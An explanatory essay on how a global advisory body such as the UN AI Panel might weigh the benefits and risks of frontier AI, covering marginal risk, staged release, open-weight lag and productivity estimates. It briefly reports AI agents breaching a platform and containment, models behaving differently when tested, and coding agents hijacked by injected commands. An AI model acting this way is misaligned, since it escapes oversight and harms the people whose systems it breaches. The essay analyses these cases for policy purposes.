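# Weighing the benefits and risks of frontier AI: cost-benefit assessment by a global advisory body

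## What global advisory bodies on AI do, and what cost-benefit assessment means

Frontier AI usually means general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Most of the strongest are large language models. These learn from very large amounts of text and computer code to predict the next token, a unit usually a little smaller than a word. This training gives them the ability to write, translate, work through problems and produce working software. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), an expert body of the United Nations (the UN Panel for short), uses the training method to explain why models can write fluent but false sentences, a familiar weakness. A model learns many ways to change a sentence that leave it equally fluent, but far fewer of those changes keep it true. For example, putting another person's name into a biography leaves the grammar intact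 but may make the facts wrong. Developers now also connect models to web browsers, code editors and other tools, turning them into agents that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision.

Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, but very few organisations build the models behind it. The UN Panel counted 59 notable AI models produced by institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. Private firms made 91 per cent of them. A handful of companies therefore make most of the decisions about what to release, to whom and with which safeguards, and the effects reach every country. Governments have set up several expert bodies to tell them what these systems can do. It would be harder to judge whether a new capability does more good than harm, and to turn that judgement into regulation without needlessly hindering innovation.

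Economists have a standard method for judgements of this kind. Cost-benefit analysis adds up the gains and losses from each option in one unit, usually money, and compares the totals. Suppose a company has trained a model that is exceptionally good at finding security holes in software. The case is hypothetical and the figures are invented:

- Release to everyone: $5 billion of gains from faster repairs, less $4 billion of expected losses from attacks, leaves $1 billion.
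- Release to vetted defenders first: $3.5 billion of gains, less $1 billion of expected losses, leaves $2.5 billion.

The second option has the larger net benefit, although its gains are smaller. A general release also does more good than harm, so someone who checked only that would have picked the worse option. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so the calculation treats a 10 per cent chance of a $40 billion disaster the same as a certain loss of $4 billion.

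### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

In that example, the 10 per cent and the $40 billion come from risk assessment, which estimates how likely and how large a harm is. Choosing between the two releases is risk management. Computer security specialists can reasonably be asked to make the estimates, but their training gives them no special authority over the choice, which also depends on who bears the losses and how much people should pay to avoid a rare disaster. Cost-benefit analysis involves both assessment and management, because nobody can compute a total without putting values on the outcomes. An expert body that publishes a total has therefore already made some decisions that governments may regard as theirs.

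The United Nations separates assessing AI risks from managing them. On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres appealed to member states for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. News agencies differ on how much he asked for. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged states to develop the framework within a year, while dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that he called on them "to begin discussions" on one. Before the meeting, Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* reported that the organisers did not plan to negotiate formal rules. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg that 135 countries had mentioned AI at the General Assembly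 that September, up from close to 50 a year earlier, and that countries' capacity to assess and manage the risks remained deeply uneven. A shared scientific body can do some of the assessing for countries that lack the means.

### The UN Panel

The proposal for such a body came from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, the report found that seven countries were party to all and 118 were party to none. It recommended an independent scientific panel, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the UN committee on atomic radiation as precedents. The panel would publish quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, reports on new risks as they appeared, and an annual report on capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties.

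UN member states agreed to create the AI Scientific Panel in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, then spent several months negotiating its terms, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The UN General Assembly adopted the terms without a vote on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* of the Panel (2025).

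The Panel has 40 members from every region, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair it. The resolution tasks the Panel with synthesising and analysing "existing research related to the opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, as quoted in Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*. The Panel therefore has to consider benefits as well as harms, which suits cost-benefit assessment. But the restriction to existing research makes unreleased models harder to assess, because there will be little research on them.

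The resolution also limits the Panel to non-military AI, so its assessment of the hypothetical cyber model would be incomplete. Armed forces would be among the most eager users of a tool that finds security holes, but the Panel could not count the benefits they gained or the damage they caused.

The Panel says it must remain "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Its members may explain what the evidence implies for a decision, but governments make the decision. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, supports this kind of caution in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He argues that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, and that institutions lose authority when they fail to balance the two.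 A panel that told the United States or China to hold back a particular model would immediately test that balance.

### Two neighbouring bodies

Other expert groups do some of the same work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) synthesises the evidence on the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI. The nations that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, in the UK, commissioned the report series. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to its advisory panel, and over 100 experts contributed. Its stated scope excludes benefits, so a cost-benefit analysis can use it for the costs but needs other sources for the benefits. The report and the UN Panel also share members, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent groups would be. Bengio has a leading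 role in both, and at least three other members of the Panel (Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) are among the report's authors.

The EU's AI Act scientific panel, in place since June 2026, works much more closely with regulators. Its experts help enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models and alert the authorities to systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, they have already supplied questions for the requests for information that the EU's AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The office asked the companies for all instances in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in response. The panel can therefore help obtain facts that the UN Panel mostly has to wait for someone to publish. However, it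 serves only one jurisdiction, and its November 2026 discussions covered model evaluations and several kinds of risk, from cyberattacks to loss of control, but not benefits.

### What the UN Panel has weighed so far

Of these bodies, only the UN Panel has a remit wide enough to cover both benefits and risks. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. At the launch, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced a first comprehensive report for 2027. According to the web page for the *Preliminary Report*, the comprehensive report is intended for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027. On 21 September 2026, the Panel released a thematic brief on the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which it announced under the title *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss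 of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). News coverage up to late November showed no further publication.

The preliminary report covers seven domains, from the science of AI and its uses in health and farming to the economy, security, human rights, child safety and governance. The UN Panel calls its analysis "balanced", which it defines as "a commitment to evaluating empirical data without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This is a standard for handling evidence, and a report can meet it without showing, or trying to show, whether the gains from AI exceed the losses. The members also chose to cover only some of the most pressing opportunities and risks, so any total of these would depend on who chose them.

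The benefits and harms the Panel lists would be hard to add up in any case, because some are counts of people or files, others are rates from particular studies, and none is given a monetary value. The benefits include AI screening of over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and AI assistance that cut the work of screening scientific literature by roughly 60 per cent in some settings. The harms include more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child abuse that the Internet Watch Foundation assessed in 2025, and attacks that tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts. The Indian programme also relied on an existing care network for follow-up treatment, so crediting AI with all the eyesight the programme saved would overstate AI's contribution.

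The passage on cyber capabilities comes closest to the hypothetical case. Mozilla fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser in 2025. In April 2026, with the help of advanced models, it fixed 423. The Panel points out that attackers can use the same ability. It does not estimate how many of those bugs attackers would have found or how much damage they would have done with them, and the benefit of the 423 repairs cannot be calculated without both numbers.

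The preliminary report contains no net figure for the benefits and risks of AI as a whole or of any single system, and it does not rank policy options. The closest it comes to a ranking is a table of four ways to publish a model, from proprietary to fully open development. Across the table, outsiders' control over the model rises from "none" to "maximum". The developer's ability to mitigate misuse starts at "maximum but currently insufficient" and falls to "almost none" as soon as the model's trained parameters become public. The Panel does not weigh these two effects against each other.

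Elsewhere, the Panel's members come close to prescribing policy. They write that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that a ban on all access to generative AI for minors would conflict with beneficial uses in education and healthcare. Both statements may well be right, but each rests on a judgement that some gains outweigh some losses, and the Panel does not explain how it reached that judgement.

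The total is missing partly because, in the UN Panel's view, many of the inputs do not exist. The Panel names seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. One is whether productivity gains on single tasks add up to gains for whole economies. Forecasts range from less than 1 per cent of extra productivity over ten years to a full-automation scenario in which output rises roughly tenfold while wages fall sharply. Another is the effect on labour markets. Employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data show effects near zero. The Panel also reports that AI is lowering the expertise a non-state group would need to develop and use a biological agent, but considers the extent of that risk poorly understood. It is similarly unsure about environmental costs, the global supply chain, and how individual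 use affects whole societies.

The Panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument and found little evidence that any of them work, because few people measure the results. For a regulator, this is the most awkward gap in the evidence. The benefit of a rule is the harm it prevents, so a regulator who does not know what a rule changes cannot estimate that benefit, even with a good estimate of the original harm. The Panel has planned a thematic brief on the effectiveness of governance instruments, which may be the most useful item on its list for cost-benefit assessment.

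### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions, but if they wait for the gaps to close, it may be too late to act. The Panel calls this the evidence dilemma and credits the idea to Bengio and colleagues. A regulator that acts early, on limited evidence, may hold back a useful product to prevent a harm that would never have happened. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence had already warned of "missed uses", benefits that people forgo through mistrust, lack of capacity or ineffective governance. Such losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people a delayed product would have helped.

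The UN Panel gives several reasons why the evidence lags. Developers know the most about their own systems and design most of the safety tests. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training. The best models score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests, so those scores can no longer be used to distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Some models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Published results age quickly. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents outperformed human researchers on work of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. The Panel already treats those scores as a minimum because capabilities have improved since.

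The Panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and lists three responses: harder tests that make a model carry out real tasks, methods for inspecting what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. Of the three, only monitoring can show how people use a system, and it helps only while someone can still act on the results.

As the Panel states it, the dilemma gives reasons both to act early and to wait. It favors early action only if mistakes from acting late are harder to undo than mistakes from acting early, and whether they are depends on the option. A company that runs a model on its own computers can narrow access if problems appear, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In the hypothetical case, the estimate of $1 billion in expected losses from a release to vetted defenders would be little better than a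 guess on the first day, but a good deal better after three months of watching them work. Releasing the model for public download would provide the same information, but only after the decision could no longer be changed.

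## Defining the decision, the options and the baseline

An expert body could assess whether the developer of the hypothetical cyber model should release it now, release it in stages or hold it back, because specialists can estimate how the outcomes of these options would differ. The body could not calculate whether the model is good or bad, because attackers and defenders can use the same skill. The balance depends on who has the model, when they get it and what they would have used instead.

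### Choosing what to compare

The advisory body cannot review every model, so it needs a rule for which capabilities trigger a review. One precedent is the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in a US executive order of October 2023. The US Department of Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration used this definition in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It covered models that had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety, such as automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model. The size requirement is easy to check, but it dates quickly as small models improve. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance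 within a year or less, a finding included on its page *Open-weight models*.

Testing for the capability directly gives a better trigger. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes a simulated corporate network in which a full attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company. It would still be a good reason to look more closely, which is all a trigger needs to provide. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that some developers already restrict models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds.

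The body must also decide what it is assessing. The UN Panel gives an example from healthcare, where general-purpose AI saves time on paperwork but people also ask the same systems about possible diagnoses. An error about a diagnosis can do far more damage than one in paperwork, so it makes sense to assess the deployed system, meaning the model together with its tools, safeguards and users. A cyber model that can only read source code its customers upload would need a different assessment from the same model with permission to probe live networks.

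The list of options matters as much as the estimates. In the earlier example, a choice between general release and a ban would have left out the best option, which was release to vetted defenders first. This is a form of staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually so that problems can appear at one stage before the next begins. Each stage has to last long enough for someone to learn from it. In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed the public release of the weights (the trained parameters) of its model GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher quoted by NTIA says substantial research on a model's effects in society takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Two weeks is enough to strengthen some controls but probably not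 to learn much about how people will use the model.

The assessment should cover a longer period than any restriction. A repair that defenders make in the third month still protects users in the thirtieth, so a comparison that ended with the restriction would miss most of that benefit.

### Marginal risk, step by step

Once the options are clear, the body needs to know how much harm each one adds. A model may explain how to attack a server, but if a web search turns up the same explanation, releasing the model adds little. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the added part marginal risk. They define it for open models as the extent to which these increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies. Their method has six steps, which they illustrate with software that finds vulnerabilities automatically:

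1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. Establish the existing risk. Attackers have long had fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and free kits for testing break-ins. They also need only one hole, whereas defenders have to worry about all of them.
3. Establish the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that one failure does not expose everything, and some pay outsiders to report bugs.
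4. Look for evidence of added risk. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for vulnerabilities with open models.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond. They can use the same models to extend their own fuzzing or to watch for signs of an attack.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

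They concluded that the marginal risk from open models was low for this threat but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies.

The low cyber rating applies to models from early 2024. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's open model could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a security hole) without human help. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so an advisory body would want to repeat the tests. But if they are right, the answer to step 4 has changed, and the assumptions in step 6 need to be checked again.

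The fourth step also allows more than one comparison. An assessor can compare the risk of a release with existing risk, or with the risk of a more restricted release of the same model. For the second comparison, the assessor must examine the restricted version carefully, because users can sometimes bypass the safeguards on closed models too. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe.

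They state that the method cannot settle a release decision by itself. It cannot weigh benefits against risks, it leaves out what people lose when a developer does not release a model, and it covers only known types of threat. It therefore supplies only part of the harm side of a cost-benefit analysis.

### How NTIA applied the idea

NTIA had to take the benefits into account as well. The executive order called for a report to the president on models with widely available weights, and the agency received 332 public comments before publishing its answer in July 2024. In the chapter *AI Model Weights*, it extends the idea to marginal benefits and sets three conditions. A risk or benefit counts only if:

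- it is larger when the weights are widely available than when they are not;
- it is larger than the risk or benefit from smaller models and from technologies other than AI, such as search engines;
- it comes from future open models, over and above those already released.

The last condition is there because a restriction comes too late for models already released. It also makes the evidence harder to find, so the evidence dilemma applies here too. Researchers mostly study released models, and NTIA acknowledges that this work provides relatively little support for predictions about future models.

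NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares restricting open weights, monitoring them while staying ready to act, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency chose monitoring. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate, and it recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and act if the risks grew. One measure it wanted the government to track was the time between a capability appearing in the leading closed models and in open ones.

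Judging each release only by the risk it adds can miss a large increase in total risk. If ten developers in turn each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each could truthfully say that its own contribution is small. NTIA rejects one version of this argument, saying that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. An advisory body could guard against the other versions by reporting two figures for each release, the risk it adds and the change in total risk since a fixed date.

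### How rivals change the baseline

In a cost-benefit analysis, the baseline is what would happen if the option under assessment were not taken. For a frontier model, that usually includes a competitor releasing a similar model. How soon that would happen limits what one developer can achieve by holding its model back.

Available estimates of the delay range from four to seven months. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, using an index that combines many tests of general ability. On cyber tasks, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model from June 2026, matched closed models from four months before on short tasks testing particular skills. On the simulated corporate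 network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index.

All these figures describe the past, but the advisory body needs a forecast. Today's open models match the closed models of last winter, but the body cannot infer from this when someone will match the model under review, particularly if that model is a large step forward. AISI makes this point about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026. It counts them among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen, and does not treat the measured gap as a prediction of when open models will catch up.

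The measured gap could also be wrong in either direction. AISI did not try hard to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly overstated the gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Open models also differ from one another. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its US government counterpart, CAISI, found another Chinese model significantly below the newest frontier models. A forecast should therefore give a range and explain the reasons for each end.

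*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the progress of open models. If attackers will soon have the capability anyway, a dispute over who may use one company's model seems beside the point. But there is still a gap of four to seven months, which AISI calls "preparation time" for defenders, and its value depends on how they use it.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. About five months after the model was announced, the same researchers wrote that similarly capable models had arrived, naming GLM-5.3. Barry's estimate suggests that they may have been early. It puts GLM-5.3, which appeared in August, six to seven months behind the frontier, level with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview came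 out. In either case, the defenders had a head start of at least several months.

Defenders have to find vulnerabilities, write fixes and get people to install them, all within their head start. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits, for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

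### The running case

The same reasoning applies to the hypothetical model, whose figures are all invented. Its developer keeps the weights on its own computers and has three options. Six months after the decision, a rival releases an equivalent model to everyone. If governments persuaded the leading developers to act together, a restriction could last 18 months before someone outside the agreement caught up.

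| Option | Access in months 0 to 6 | Access after month 6 | Access if rivals join a restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: general release now | Everyone | Everyone | No restriction |
| B: defenders only for 6 months | Vetted defenders | Everyone | Vetted defenders until month 18 |
| C: no access | Nobody | Everyone, through the rival | Nobody until month 18 |

Without coordination, options B and C delay attackers by the same six months, because the rival ends the delay in both cases. Option B also lets defenders repair software in the meantime. Option C can be better only if the danger of vetted access, such as the risk of criminals stealing a defender's login, outweighs the benefit of six months of repairs. Option A gives ordinary users the model soonest, but attackers get it on the same day as defenders.

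Any option can serve as the baseline without changing the ranking, as long as all the others are measured against it. In the earlier example, the invented totals were $1 billion for general release and $2.5 billion for defenders first, with no release at zero. If general release becomes the baseline, defenders first comes to $1.5 billion and no release to minus $1 billion, so the order is the same. Changing the rival's date, however, alters the options themselves. If the rival needed only one month, B and C would lose most of their advantage over A.

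The date may also depend on the developer's choice. General release would let competitors train their own models on the new model's answers, a technique called distillation, which might help them catch up sooner. The running case leaves this out and keeps the rival at six months under all three options. Anyone doing a real assessment should at least consider whether this simplification is safe.

An advisory body also has to decide whose options it is assessing. A single developer can do little about its rivals and may reasonably take their plans as given. But if two developers have equivalent models ready on the same day, each may reason that the other will release anyway, so its own release adds no risk, and both go ahead. Each is right about its own marginal risk, even though the two releases together cause all of the risk. A body that advises many governments can include a joint restriction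 among the options, so it should not take either developer's release as given.

It should not assume that the rival will cooperate either. If the chance of an agreement is one in four, trying for one gains 6 + 0.25 × 12 = 9 months on average, three more than the developer can get alone. Those extra months may be less valuable than the first six, since defenders would probably fix the most dangerous holes first. A longer restriction also makes ordinary users wait longer.

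### Common errors in the comparison

The simplest mistake is to compare the model with a world without AI. Software companies and attackers already use fuzzers and older models, so an assessment that credited the new model with every security hole it found, and blamed it for every attack that involved it, would exaggerate its benefits and its harms.

A subtler mistake is to consider substitutes when counting a model's harms but not its benefits, or the reverse. A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to say that attackers could use a rival's product, while claiming credit for all the repairs. Yet if the rival's product is good enough for attackers, it is probably good enough for many defenders too. A substitute also doesn't have to be equally capable. AISI estimates that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek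 V4-Pro, an open model that did worse on the test. An attacker using DeepSeek could make about 70 times as many attempts for the same money, and so may not mind that most of them fail.

The last error is to count transfers as gains. Suppose a bank pays the developer $1 million for access to the cyber model and avoids $3 million of losses, and running the model costs the developer $200,000. The bank is $2 million better off and the developer $800,000, so the total gain is $2.8 million. Adding the developer's revenue to the bank's avoided losses would give $4 million, but this counts the $1 million as a gain when it only moved from one company to the other. If the bank had previously bought a similar service from a competitor, even $2.8 million would be too high, because part of the gain would have happened anyway.

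## Estimating the benefits

The benefit of releasing a model is what people gain from it beyond what their next-best tool would have given them. No statistical agency records this amount, so an advisory body has to estimate it. It can ask users how much they value AI, measure how much more people produce with it at work, or scale up such results to a whole economy. It has to measure health gains in a separate unit. These estimates overlap, so the body cannot simply add them up.

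### What users would want in return for giving up AI

Most people pay little or nothing for AI chatbots, so revenue is a poor guide to the chatbots' value. Economists instead use consumer surplus, which is the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. They can estimate it by asking people how much money they would want in return for going without the product.

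Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed US users in July 2025 and March 2026. They asked each respondent whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refuse at each amount traces out a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value per user, which was $124.50 a month in March 2026. Multiplying by 115 million adult users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. A later survey put the total at $183 billion in July 2026 (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *What is generative AI worth?*). The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the latest growth came from new users.

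An older figure, $97 billion for 2024, comes from a Wall Street Journal article by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). They contrasted it with roughly $7 billion of US revenue from generative AI at four leading companies. In slides for a talk, Collis gives the calculation as 82.3 million users × $98 a month × 12. His demand curve shows that 42 per cent of users would rather keep the tools than take $20, and 12 per cent would turn down $400. Joining the points on the curve with straight lines reproduces the $98. About half of that comes from the part of the curve between $150 and $400, and so from the roughly one quarter of users who would refuse $150.

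The average value per user is thus far above what the typical user reported. In March 2026, half of all users would have given up AI for a month for about $11 or less. The average is still the right figure for calculating a total, but it depends heavily on how a minority answered questions about large sums. Some of these people may value AI even more than the total assumes, since 12 per cent refused $500 and Brynjolfsson and colleagues count no value above that. Others may have named a higher price than they would really insist on, because the question was hypothetical. Brynjolfsson (2025) describes a stricter kind of experiment, in which participants risk a real loss.

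For a decision about one model, the wording of the question is a bigger problem. It asks about losing every AI tool at once, whereas a restriction removes one and leaves the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant differences in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They also found that people who used several tools did not value AI significantly more than people who used one, possibly because the tools are close substitutes. Suppose an average user values AI at $124.50 a month and would get $120 of that from the second-best model (the $120 is invented for illustration). The best model then adds $4.50 a month per user, or about $6 billion a year across all US users, compared with $172 billion for all AI tools together.

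The survey method is also limited because people can say how much money they would want for giving up a tool they use every day, but they have no experience of an unreleased model on which to base an answer. Surveys leave out companies' profits and effects on third parties, such as the safety of people whose software someone else repairs.

### What people produce with AI at work

Workplace studies measure output directly. The simplest ones give randomly chosen workers an AI tool and time them on a set task. In software, such experiments have found that developers finish between 21 and 56 per cent faster, although one study of experienced open-source developers found that AI made them 19 per cent slower. Analysts usually value the time saved at the worker's wage. This assumes that people do something equally useful with the hours they save, and that the faster task had been limiting their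 output.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested the second assumption with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing and managing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year may have been using AI privately. They then followed the effect through the stages of production. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, reached these multiples of their expected output:

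- lines of code: 17.3
- commits, which are saved bundles of related changes: 2.8
- pull requests, which submit changes for others to review: 2.5
- projects worked on: 1.5
- releases of finished software: 1.3

The estimated gain is 180 per cent when measured by commits but 30 per cent when measured by releases. Releases are closer to what users care about, but even they may overstate the benefit. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for internal use, where AI may have done more good.

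The likely reason for the shrinking effect is that people still have to review, test and launch what AI writes. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at each stage, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model shows how much this matters. Let code be C and human review be H, both equal to 1 at the start, and give them equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, finished output is

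(½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If AI doubles the amount of code written and human review stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. Ten times as much code raises output by just under 26 per cent, and no amount can raise it by more than 26 per cent. The limit would rise only if AI also took over some of the reviewing.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked AI's effect on the output of 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen to 2.09 times their earlier level. Part of that increase may have come from other changes at the company, and the estimate falls to 1.46 times after adjusting for everything that affected all developers in the same month. Two stricter methods gave an average effect of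 about 14 to 18 per cent, which the researchers consider too low because these methods handle a gradually growing effect badly. The company also set no limit on spending on AI tools, so the researchers advise treating the results as an upper bound for other firms.

Pull requests are easy to count, but developers can inflate the count by, for example, splitting one piece of work into several requests. He et al. found little sign of this. The typical request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the additional requests were more often new features and bug fixes than routine maintenance. The researchers could not measure what the additional code achieved.

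The increase also had drawbacks that the count of pull requests does not capture. Each reviewer handled twice as many requests, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, which by the end was roughly $19 per pull request. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, which is some reassurance about quality, although hidden defects can take longer to appear.

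A benefit estimate should subtract the costs of using AI. Suppose a developer who costs $80 an hour saves ten hours with AI, but colleagues who cost the same spend four extra hours reviewing the work, and the tool costs $100. The gross saving is $800, but the net saving is $380.

### Scaling up to the whole economy

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on the US economy over ten years with a short formula:

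productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on them

If a task accounts for 2 per cent of the economy and AI makes it 10 per cent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2 per cent fewer resources. The general result is called Hulten's theorem, and it works best for small improvements to existing tasks.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula to estimate the gain in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Their estimate was almost ten times as large. Each of the formula's two terms is the product of two numbers, so there are four inputs to compare.

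| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value of exposed tasks | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of tasks affected, which is 4.6 per cent for Acemoglu and 30 per cent for Aghion and Bunel. This difference causes most of the gap between their results. If Acemoglu had used the larger share of tasks and kept his other inputs, his result would have risen from 0.7 to more than 4.5 per cent. If he had changed only the labour saving instead, using the larger figure, it would have risen to 1.0 per cent.

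The evidence for the disputed inputs is weak. The 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision, which estimated how many tasks US firms could profitably automate at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22 per cent a year, which would raise the share to about half within ten years. Their 60 per cent comes from research on the abilities that jobs require. That figure is a share of tasks, so they have to assume that the share of GDP is similar. An advisory body could learn more by studying where firms find AI worth paying for than by refining estimates of time saved per task.

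Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with earlier technologies. If AI matched the electrification of Europe in the 1920s, annual productivity growth would rise by 1.3 percentage points. If it matched the digital boom in the United States around 2000, the rise would be 0.8 points. This method doesn't need the four inputs, but its result depends entirely on which technology AI resembles.

Both sets of inputs date from 2024 and rely on experiments with early chatbots and autocomplete tools. More recent forecasts still disagree. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) expects AI to raise US productivity and GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035 and nearly 3 per cent by 2055. He thinks AI could substantially affect 40 per cent of GDP, twice Acemoglu's share of exposed tasks, so wide exposure need not produce a large gain within ten years. Three OECD economists,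 Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, estimate that AI will add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, or very roughly 3 to 9 per cent over a decade. Their abstract appears in *奇跡か伝説か?*, a post by the Japanese blogger himaginary (2025).

The highest of these estimates came from an AI developer, Anthropic. Its *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used the company's model Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI. Claude's answers implied a time saving of about 80 per cent per task. If the whole US economy adopted such models within ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 per cent a year and total factor productivity by 1.1 per cent. The calculation leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting answers outside the conversation, which would lower the estimate,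 and any improvement in the models, which would raise it. Anthropic later roughly halved the 1.8 per cent to account for tasks that Claude failed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

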